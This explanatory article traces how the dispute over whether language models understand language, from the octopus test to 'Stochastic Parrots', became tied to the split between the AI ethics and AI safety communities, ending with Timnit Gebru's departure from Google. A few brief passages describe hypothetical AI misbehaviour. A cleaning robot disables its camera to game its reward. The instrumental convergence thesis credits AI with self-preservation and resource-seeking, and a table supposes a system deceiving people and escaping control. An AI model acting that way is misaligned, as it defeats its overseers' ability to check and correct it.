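# How disputes over whether language models understand came to divide AI ethics and AI safety

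## Two research communities and the question of understanding, before 2020

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict text and is usually trained further to follow instructions. Since 2020, researchers have argued over whether LLMs understand language, and observers have come to associate the sceptical answer with the AI ethics community and the opposite answer with the AI safety community. Both communities worry about the effects of AI on society, but they have different priorities. The ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who put fairness, accountability, labour and the present harms of deployed systems first. The safety community gives priority to the risks of losing control of advanced AI and of the catastrophic harm it could cause. Both communities, and the friction between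 them, are older than the dispute about LLMs.

During training, the network receives a stretch of text from a huge collection and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The finished network writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train it further on sample conversations and ratings of answers so that it responds to requests rather than just continuing text.

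When a language model learns to predict text from text alone, nothing in that training connects the word "milk" with milk. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), a survey by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, reports that sceptics about language models' understanding base their case on this. The sceptics hold that such training teaches the form of language (the observable string of words) but not its meaning (what links the string to something outside language, such as objects or a speaker's intent). Their critics accuse them of "AI denialism".

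### What people mean by "understanding"

A good deal of this argument comes from people using one word for different things. At least four need separating.

One meaning of understanding is competent behaviour. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines this mathematically: a domain is a set of questions, and a system understands the domain if it can answer them satisfactorily. The set is nearly always too large to cover in full, so a tester can only test a sample and estimate how well the system would do on the rest. The definition does not depend on how the system arrives at its answers, but an answer with a good explanation counts for more because the explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody asked.

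Others use "understanding" to mean grounding, a connection between words and what they refer to, through perception, action or interaction. The worry that a system could manipulate words without this connection is decades old. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but produces sensible Chinese replies, without understanding them, by following written rules for manipulating the characters. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad recast the problem in 1990. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells it, a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, so at some point the symbols have to be connected to things in the world. The best-known version for LLMs, a thought experiment about an octopus, appeared in 2020.

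A third idea is that understanding requires a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system uses to produce its output. *Beyond World Models* (2025) collects statements of this view from two prominent AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. LeCun wrote in 2022 that machine learning systems were still far less reliable than humans and that learning world models might be the remedy. Ng judged in 2023 that LLMs already build world models complex enough for them to understand the world "to some extent". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects this criterion. It argues that a world model is another computational artefact whose significance depends on the people who interpret it, so enriching the model brings a machine no closer to meaning.

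Finally, "understanding" can refer to communicative intent or experience: meaning something by one's words, grasping what another person means by theirs, or being conscious of doing so. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) isolates the role of consciousness using the philosophical "zombie", which is identical to a human being except that it has no conscious experience. People who say the zombie understands and people who say it does not are using different definitions, which the paper argues AI researchers conflate.

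A chatbot that reads the sentence "The milk has gone sour" may advise against putting the milk in coffee, translate the sentence into Turkish and explain what bacteria do to lactose. This is competent behaviour, even though the chatbot has had no contact with the milk. A refrigerator with a chemical sensor that lights a lamp when milk turns is grounded in a modest way, since its signal depends on the actual milk, but it cannot answer questions about it. Whether the chatbot also has a world model depends on what happens inside it. It may have an internal state that represents the condition of the milk, changes on news that the carton spent three days in the sun and then alters every later answer, or it may have only a store of associations good enough for the questions people usually ask. A system could have both the competence and the internal state and still not warn anyone in the way a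 flatmate does by calling out the sentence.

These separations also appear in experiments. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) probed the internal activity of six language models for a representation of what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish. The probe found one in all six, but three of the models still responded to the literal content rather than the intent. People could cite this result as evidence that those three models understand or that they don't. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) deals with such cases by granting LLMs functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not embodied and experiential understanding.

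### Where AI ethics came from

AI ethics grew out of several kinds of work. Peter Asaro of The New School, writing in Public Seminar, calls it an amalgamation of perspectives and doubts that it is a distinct field. The earliest work was philosophical and dealt with questions such as whether a computer could be programmed to make ethical decisions. Software engineers, separately, had long worried about safety-critical systems such as flight control. In the 2010s came sociological and technical studies of how automated systems treat different groups of people, and it was mainly these studies that shaped the present community. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) likewise dates the community's momentum to when deployed systems began to produce visible, documented harms.

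The most famous of these studies, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Existing test collections were of little use because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, labelled each by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use, and compared error rates across combinations of sex and skin type. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%, and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a gap that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

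People could already see bias in language systems, too, without a theory of machine understanding. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier work on Word2Vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Researchers used those numbers to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" and got "homemaker". Word2Vec is far simpler than an LLM, but it had picked up a stereotype from word statistics alone.

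*Gender Shades* appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, held at New York University in February 2018. The conference took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting. According to ACM FAccT, it grew out of a workshop series that had run for over four years, and the organisers expected the first meeting to draw more than 450 people from computer science, law, the social sciences and public policy.

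### Where AI safety came from

AI safety began with a speculation by the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's idea and gives the aim of their organisation, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), as preventing an intelligence explosion from causing a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell restated it in *Human Compatible* in 2019.

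The safety argument rests mainly on two claims, which Häggström (2024) sets out from the safety side in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable machine need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that nearly any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help it achieve that goal. If both theses hold, a superhuman system with slightly wrong aims could come into conflict with humanity. This argument concerns the system's goals and capability, and does not require its words to have meaning in Searle's or Harnad's sense.

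In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) opened a more practical branch by recasting the subject as the study of accidents in machine learning. Their running example is an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. It cannot check with a human about every object, so it needs some way to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. The researchers argued that people could work on all of these problems without invoking superintelligence, which they thought tended to produce imprecise speculation. They kept some distance from what they called the "Futurist Community" of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's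 institutes, and they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy.

Even the futurists had written about bias. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a Cambridge handbook, opens with the example of a bank whose mortgage algorithm turns down black applicants although the bank has withheld their race from it. The cause may be the applicants' addresses, which can stand in for race, but if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, an auditor may never find out. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that this might already be happening, and they turn to general AI only after discussing it.

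The two subjects also appeared together at the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), held in New Orleans three weeks before the New York conference. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists an hour on value alignment (how to make an AI system's goals match human values) followed directly by an hour on bias and fairness, with the same chair. The conference also included a public panel on superhuman intelligence and a talk on civil rights by Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union. Its sponsors included two organisations concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The programme shows that a single conference could plausibly claim both subjects in 2018, though not that the participants agreed or even mixed much.

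### The quarrel over near and long term

Relations were sometimes unfriendly. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that worry about an existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", including racism and sexism in everyday algorithms. People have repeated this distraction argument ever since. Ng had compared fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed such AI was imminent.

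Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divided the disputants into "presentists" and "futurists". He described futurists as motivated either by the old ambition to build general intelligence or by an ethical view that counts future lives equally with present ones. Baum notes the irony that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias also leads some futurists to neglect racial bias in favour of the far future. Among the presentists, Crawford cared about discrimination, but many others were engineers who found talk of superintelligence untestable and bad for their field's reputation. Some of these engineers took little interest in social questions, so Baum's presentists were not the same group as the later AI ethics community.

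By 2019 the split was familiar enough for a leading journal to publish an argument against it. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described two camps and called the divide a mistake. They gave two practical reasons. Policies and collaborations set up for current problems could shape what happens later, and researchers working on immediate problems could use the long-term camp's forecasting.

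In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. These don't always go together. An unjust algorithm in use today, for example, might entrench inequality for generations, a long-term effect of present technology. They suspected that a central cause of the divide was the tension between working on extreme risks and working on well-understood ones. They also identified underlying moral disagreements, such as whether the worst-off or people now alive deserve priority, and factual ones, such as how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can usefully prepare for distant problems.

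Their list does not include whether machines understand language. Their paper came out in February 2020, just before the LLM dispute, and was meant to identify the beliefs that separated the camps, so the omission is fairly strong evidence that the division did not begin with that question. Some caution is warranted because Baum worked at an institute for global catastrophic risk and Prunkl at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford. A fairness researcher making the same list might have included more about power and whose views are heard, but would have had less obvious reason to add the semantics of neural networks.

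### Four consistent positions

Whether LLMs understand is a separate question from which harms should come first. Combining the answers gives four positions, and a reasonable person could argue for any of them.

| | Present harms first | Catastrophe first |
|---|---|---|
| **LLMs understand** | A system can grasp language well and still reproduce the prejudices in its data; its skill makes employers and officials readier to rely on it. | A system that grasps human aims and its own situation can deceive people and escape their control. |
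| **LLMs do not understand** | Fluent text misleads people into trusting a machine that repeats patterns, prejudice included. | A system can pursue a badly chosen objective effectively, and do great damage, without grasping what anything means. |

The top-right and bottom-left cells are the familiar ones, but the other two are equally coherent. A system that understands can still discriminate, just as a human loan officer can understand every word of an application and turn it down because of the applicant's race. A system can also be dangerous without understanding. The cleaning robot that switches off its camera has no notion of tidiness, and the same fault would be dangerous in a machine that ran a power station. Ng's views nearly fit the top-left cell, since he dismissed fears of advanced AI in 2015 and credited LLMs with some understanding in 2023.

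Although these views can be combined consistently, they are still related. Someone who doubts that LLMs are competent, or that they contain a usable model of the world, has a reason to expect less from their successors and so to worry less about losing control of them soon. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as arguably one of the root differences between the camps, and these doubts bear directly on it. Doubts about grounding or conscious experience have little or no bearing on it, because a system might lack both and still be extremely capable. And no view about LLMs settles whether the worst-off people alive today have a stronger claim than future generations. Logic alone would therefore predict a tilt towards the two familiar combinations, and only for some senses of "understand", but it does not explain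 why so many people gathered in them after 2020.

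## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning, 2020 to 2021

At the July 2020 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the linguists Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University claimed that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. People still debate the sceptical case in the form set out in their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and won the award for best paper on the conference theme.

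Bender and Koller first objected to how people described language models. Researchers had credited BERT, a language model from Google, with understanding the relationships between sentences, and journalists passed such claims on to the public. Bender and Koller thought the field was progressing quickly without having checked that it was working toward the right goal. They still thought language models might well become important components of a system that did understand.

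### Form, intent and meaning

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an expression, such as passing on a fact or getting somebody to open a window. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I* between the set of expressions *E* and the set of intents *I*. It contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*, and understanding means recovering *i* from *e*.

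Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional or "standing" meaning, which stays constant across all uses of an expression. The speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent, and the listener combines that meaning with knowledge of the situation to guess the intent. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects their account to an older distinction in philosophy between linguistic meaning and speaker meaning. For Bender and Koller, both kinds of meaning depend on something outside language, because even a standing meaning needs an interpretation, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

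Their argument can then be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

- Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
- The training data of a language model contain only form.
- Data that show only one side of a relation do not carry enough information for anyone to learn the relation.
- Therefore a system that learns only from such data cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.

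Bender and Koller also predict that a system that learned from form alone would eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This goes further than Searle's Chinese room, where the replies are faultless and only the understanding is missing. The prediction needs the extra assumption that no amount of skill with form can substitute for the missing relation. Much of the later quarrel was about this prediction, although the complaint about wording would hold without it.

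### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They find telegraphs that earlier visitors left and start chatting through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. It may also notice that certain words appear in similar places and treat them as roughly interchangeable. But it could not pick out the coconut from a row of objects.

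O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B. At first this works, because A and B mostly exchanged small talk to pass the evenings. Small talk has a social purpose, so a reply only has to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what a rope or a coconut is, so it cannot try the design. But it may have noticed that these words occur in much the same contexts as "nail" and "mango", and that B used to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A may well be satisfied, but in Bender and Koller's view this is because A supplies all the meaning in the reply.

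Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what the message is about. Bender and Koller say O would fail the test here if A survived long enough to notice the deception.

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Its first reply was "You're not going to get away with this!" Given a longer prompt that presented the answer as a survival expert's, it recommended punching the bear and running to the store, or strapping the sticks to one's chest. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

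The claim about arithmetic failed almost immediately. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which had over 200 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 that Bender and Koller used. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long essay on the debate, Michael (2020) reports that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and gave reasonable advice about the bear. The bear result is harder to interpret because Branwen had to craft the prompt carefully, and the model may have roughly recalled some of the many pages of bear advice on the web.

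Bender responded to such trials in the conference chat by saying that the story shows what is missing from a language model's input and was never about whether O could fool A in a given situation. Michael agrees that Bender and Koller meant it as an illustration. This reading protects the thesis but makes the prediction very weak. If the claim is only that there is some test the system would fail, no list of tests it has passed can refute it.

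The paper also includes two less dramatic thought experiments. In one, a language model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without seeing what any program does when it runs, and then has to run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and separately on photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller grant that both tests are ridiculous and unfair, and they say this is because the training data lack the necessary information.

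They also cite research on children, since people often assume that a child learns to talk just by listening. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. Infants who were learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence about machines. Television supplies pictures as well as words, so a shortage of links between words and the world can't be the whole explanation, and a machine might learn differently from a child.

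### How far the argument reaches

Bender and Koller's thesis is narrower than its later reputation suggests, since it applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings. They accept that a learner could pick up some meaning from text paired with photographs, from sentence pairs labeled by whether one follows from the other, or from conversations labeled by whether they succeeded.

The last of these matters for chatbots, which are usually trained further on people's ratings of their answers. A rating records whether a reply suited somebody, so on Bender and Koller's terms it arguably supplies something beyond form. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, made a related point in a 2023 interview, Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, saying that training on human preferences takes a system far beyond learning from raw text. Strictly speaking, then, the octopus argument applies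 to a language model before this extra training.

Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any matched sentences. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if these programs became as accurate as ones trained on matched sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that meaning cannot be learned from form. But they also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. That is possible, but a sceptic can say the same about any task. Michael warns both sides against discounting every success as a flaw in the test while treating failures, such as GPT-2's nonsense about bears, as evidence.

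### The replies

Michael mainly objects to the premise that a relation cannot be learned from data showing only one side of it. Statisticians often recover things that are absent from their data. In a hidden Markov model, for example, a series of unseen states produces a series of observations. A learner can sometimes reconstruct the states from the observations alone, though it helps a great deal to know in advance what kind of model to look for. Matching the reconstructed states to the real ones may then take very little additional information.

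Michael applies this to the octopus with an example about colour. Suppose O has worked out where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these terms refers to. It then follows the cable ashore, where A shows it examples of light, dark, warm and the rest. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. He thinks O learned the word's meaning partly underwater and partly on land. Bender accepted in the chat that a "toe hold" in the world, combined with the patterns in language, could in principle take a learner a long way.

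Michael also disputes the premise that the data contain only form. GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a function gives the right output. Bender and Koller had answered that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret these tests. Michael replies that the learner needs no special equipment. If the text gives a function and its input, and the output comes next, then predicting the next token already amounts to running the function.

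This reduces the thesis to the claim that a learner needs some link between language and the world, which could be small and might even be a built-in assumption about what the world is like. Michael still thinks Bender and Koller were right about something important. People write about unusual things more than ordinary ones, so "pigs fly" may well be more common in text than "pigs walk". A model of text absorbs true statements along with common beliefs, school lessons and claims in the news, and nothing in its training marks out the true ones, so a person who wants only facts from it has to supply the notion of a fact.

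Potts had published a reply in October 2020, which concluded, as quoted by Luohan Academy, that "we have no reason to think that language models cannot" achieve understanding. In one argument, he extended the point about unit tests to ordinary language. People tend to say things that are true, so the frequency of sentences carries some information about the world. Potts and five colleagues were more cautious in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They conceded that the best models of the time lapsed into incoherence, and that it was far from obvious that such models could ever understand. But they called scepticism about future models possibly "premature", because nobody had given a decisive reason why those models could not understand.

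### What a learner can provably get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the point about unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagined a learner that gets more help than real text offers. The learner can pick any two expressions and any context (the text around them), and it gets a truthful answer about whether the two have the same value there. A line in a program asserting that *x* equals 3 provides one such answer without the learner having to ask.

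The learner has to build a representation of each expression from these answers. A second procedure, which cannot ask questions, then receives two representations and a context and has to decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner can "emulate" the meanings in a class of languages if this decision is right for every pair of valid expressions, in every context and every language in the class.

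Whether a learner can recover meaning from being told which expressions are equal depends on a property called strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Sums of whole numbers form such a language, since 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. To represent an expression, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, check whether each one equals the expression, stop at the first that does and store that string's position. It always stops, because it eventually reaches the expression itself. For both 2+6 and 4+4 it stops at "8", so they get the same number, while expressions with different values get different numbers.

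In most languages people use, what an expression refers to can depend on its context. The value of *x* changes from program to program, and "she" refers to different people in different sentences. For such cases, Merrill and colleagues construct an example with a secret number *m*, which may be infinite. Each program contains an ordinary number *n* and a function that returns whether *n* is less than *m*. The learner has to represent the function so that the representation shows, for every *n*, whether the function's output is the same as "True".

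Suppose the learner has asked about various values of *n* up to 1,000, and the answer was always yes. Then *m* might be infinite, but it might also be 1,001. The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it builds the same representations, but at *n* = 1,001 the function returns "True" in one case and "False" in the other. If the learner asks more questions, the same problem arises at a higher number, so no learner can handle every possible *m* with a finite number of questions.

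This supports Bender and Koller on one point, that assertions in text do not guarantee that a learner can work out what everything means, but it shows little about practical limits. If *n* could never exceed a million, about twenty well-chosen questions would be enough to find it. A person given only the same answers would fail just as the machine does. The definition also allows no mistakes. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder than code.

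The positive result is also limited, because a learner that succeeds with sums knows that 2+6 goes with 8 but has not learned what eight coconuts look like. Whether it therefore lacks the meaning of "eight" depends on the definition of meaning, which is the premise disputed in the last of these replies.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning must be a link to things outside language. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and can reason about the king of San Francisco, who does not exist. Even "postage stamp" does not seem to get its meaning from the objects it refers to. A country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and people would still recognise them as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill explain this by saying that a stamp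 is, roughly, something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. On their account, the meaning lies in how the concept relates to others such as payment and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role.

If that is right, text is a reasonable place to learn meanings, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. It also follows that one has to look at how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell which meanings it has, since its training data and objective are not enough. They cite a study by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained only on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, and another by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to match their own structure to the real one. This is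 close to what Michael imagined for the octopus and the word "lavender".

Piantadosi and Hill answer the objection about reference better than the one about intent. Bender and Koller define meaning by what speakers want to achieve, and a good account of what "postage stamp" means does not show that a language model wants to achieve anything. Piantadosi and Hill argue separately that a model's words express its internal states and so carry intent in one sense. They also think large models probably do some implicit planning of what they write, though this was largely conjecture in 2022.

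Some philosophers also doubt that relations between concepts are enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even if meaning comes from rules of inference, it requires some interaction with the world, for instance to connect "this is a cat" with seeing a cat and with what one does next. Piantadosi and Hill concede part of this point. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, but they admit that the octopus lacks some parts, such as what a coconut looks like, and expect that perception and action would give machines a richer understanding.

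Another answer to the problem is that a speaker's words can refer to things through the community's use of those words. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) that people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy, even if they have never perceived it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. Language models that learn from the community's texts may inherit reference in much the same way. On this view, words still need a connection to the world, but each learner does not have to establish it alone.

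The conclusion that text can teach no meaning looks too strong, unless one defines meaning as something only a being with its own purposes and contact with the world can have. The weaker claims hold up better. Text leaves out some of what people know about the things they talk about, and a fluent reply is poor evidence of how a system produced it. For people worried about losing control of advanced AI, the most important part of the argument was the prediction that systems trained on text would reach a limit in what they could do, which was also the first part that GPT-3 weakened.

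### From an octopus to a parrot

Near the end of his 2020 essay, Michael connected the octopus argument to the question of which harms of AI deserve attention, which the argument itself does not address. He argued that people who credit a language model with understanding will end up asking whether it holds reprehensible opinions, when they should be asking who built it, how they use it and whom it harms. On the last question he cited Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*.

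The following March, at the FAccT conference, Bender, Gebru and colleagues joined the two subjects in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on whether language models can be too big. Gebru had by then left Google after a dispute over the paper (Tech Brew, *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*, 2021). In about two years, models had grown from BERT's 340 million parameters to the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch-C. The paper makes several separate criticisms of the push for larger models, and some depend on the claim about meaning much more than others.

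"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the environmental impact and financial cost of language models, concerns that do not depend on the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. This is an extreme case because of the search. Training one basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. With this kind of search, an improvement of 0.1 on a standard score for English–German translation cost about $150,000 in computing.

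In its discussion of environmental harm, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) focuses on who bears it. The paper asks whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, which may be mostly under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. This objection does not depend on whether the models understand language, since a model that fully understood English would use just as much electricity.

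The charge about training data is equally independent. Bender and colleagues show how people drop out at each stage of collecting web text, so even a very large collection is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's data by following links from the discussion site Reddit, whose American users in 2016 were 67% men and 64% aged 18 to 29. In surveys, women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Cleaning the data can exclude more people. The makers of one large collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad words". Most of these concern sex, and they include words that gay and transgender people use about themselves, so the filter also removed pages from those communities.

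Models learn from the text that remains, and BERT, for instance, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Bender and colleagues add that a model can preserve the attitudes of the period when its makers collected the text, because retraining it often enough to keep up with social movements would cost too much. They recommend collecting only as much data as developers can afford to document. All of this would apply equally to a far simpler system, as the Word2Vec "homemaker" example showed, and to a system that understood every word of its training data.

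The charge of misdirected research relies on the octopus thought experiment. Bender and colleagues state flatly that language models do not actually understand language, and they cite Bender and Koller for the theory. Experiments also supported the claim. On one test of reasoning about arguments, BERT's impressive score dropped to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions, which removed the verbal cues it had relied on. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored well below chance on examples designed so that judging by word overlap gave the wrong answer.

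Bender and colleagues therefore conclude that beating such tests may bring the field no closer to machines that understand, and they point out that the effort takes time away from other approaches. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, much of this argument fails, because learning from text would be one reasonable way to build understanding. Part of the complaint would still hold, because work on giant models leaves less time for methods that suit the many languages with little written material.

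The remaining charge is that models produce fluent text, which readers assume someone meant. People interpret language by guessing at the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it, and they can't easily stop when the source is a machine. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words it has observed, based on how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by probability.

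In the octopus paper, Bender and Koller had allowed that BERT probably learned something about meaning, if only an incomplete reflection of it. Bender and colleagues go further, writing that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent or in "any model of the world". Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a fair reason to doubt that the system has intentions like a speaker's, but it does not show that the system has no internal model of the world. Whether it has one depends on what training produced inside it, and people can settle that only by looking.

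The harms the paper lists under this heading depend on much weaker assumptions than the metaphor does. Stereotypes in generated text may hurt readers, or readers may absorb them. Extremists can fill a message board with generated posts from invented supporters, so that potential recruits feel surrounded by like-minded people. Fluent mistranslations can go unnoticed. The paper cites a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

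Bender and colleagues trace each of these risks to the fact that nobody is accountable for what the model writes. That would still be true if language models turned out to understand a great deal. The extremists would probably find a model more useful if it understood the people it was writing to. Bender and colleagues also mention a risk that doesn't depend on how readers interpret text. People can get large models to output personal information from their training data, and larger models are more vulnerable to this than smaller ones.

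A reader could reject the parrot metaphor entirely and still accept most of the paper's recommendations. It is hard to see scepticism about understanding as the foundation of the AI ethics community's case, because in this paper it directly supports one charge and gives the paper its name.

### Who shared the doubts

Researchers at AI companies, as well as the companies' critics, had doubts about language models. In December 2019, McClelland, Hill and colleagues wrote in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* that most current models focused too closely on language itself. Three of the five listed DeepMind or Google Research as an affiliation. One of them was Felix Hill. Less than three years later, he and Piantadosi argued that language models had probably already captured important aspects of meaning. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language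 Models*, about half of those who work on language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

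## The Google dismissals and the naming of two camps, December 2020 to 2022

Google's objections to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had little to do with whether language models understand anything. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, gave staff several reasons for them, and none concerned understanding. Within three months, Google had parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Many people came to know the paper's claim that language models lack understanding as part of a complaint about how large companies treat their critics.

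### Two accounts of Gebru's exit

The paper began when Gebru messaged Bender to ask whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender replied, "Sorry, I haven't!", according to SouthGATV's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*, a reprint of a CNN Business article. The subject mattered to Google, which in late 2019 had begun using such models to help answer one in ten English-language searches by American users. About a year later, it was using them for nearly all searches in English.

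Dean had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's drawbacks, Simonite reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). But in late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, an executive, told her in a video meeting to retract the paper. Gebru described the meeting in an email to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain and their allies. Platformer reproduces the email in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She was invited to the meeting about two and a half hours beforehand. She had until 27 November to retract the paper, in a week when most people would be away, although she had told the public relations and policy staff about it before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had written them.

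Much of Gebru's email was about diversity at Google. She wrote that women made up only about 14% of that year's hires in her part of the company and that managers had no incentive to do better. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference" and to think about outside pressure, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus.

Dean gave a different account in an email to staff, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then decided it was not good enough to publish because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru responded with conditions for staying at Google, including that Dean name everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. She said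 that if Google refused, she would leave and work out an end date. Dean wrote that the company accepted her resignation.

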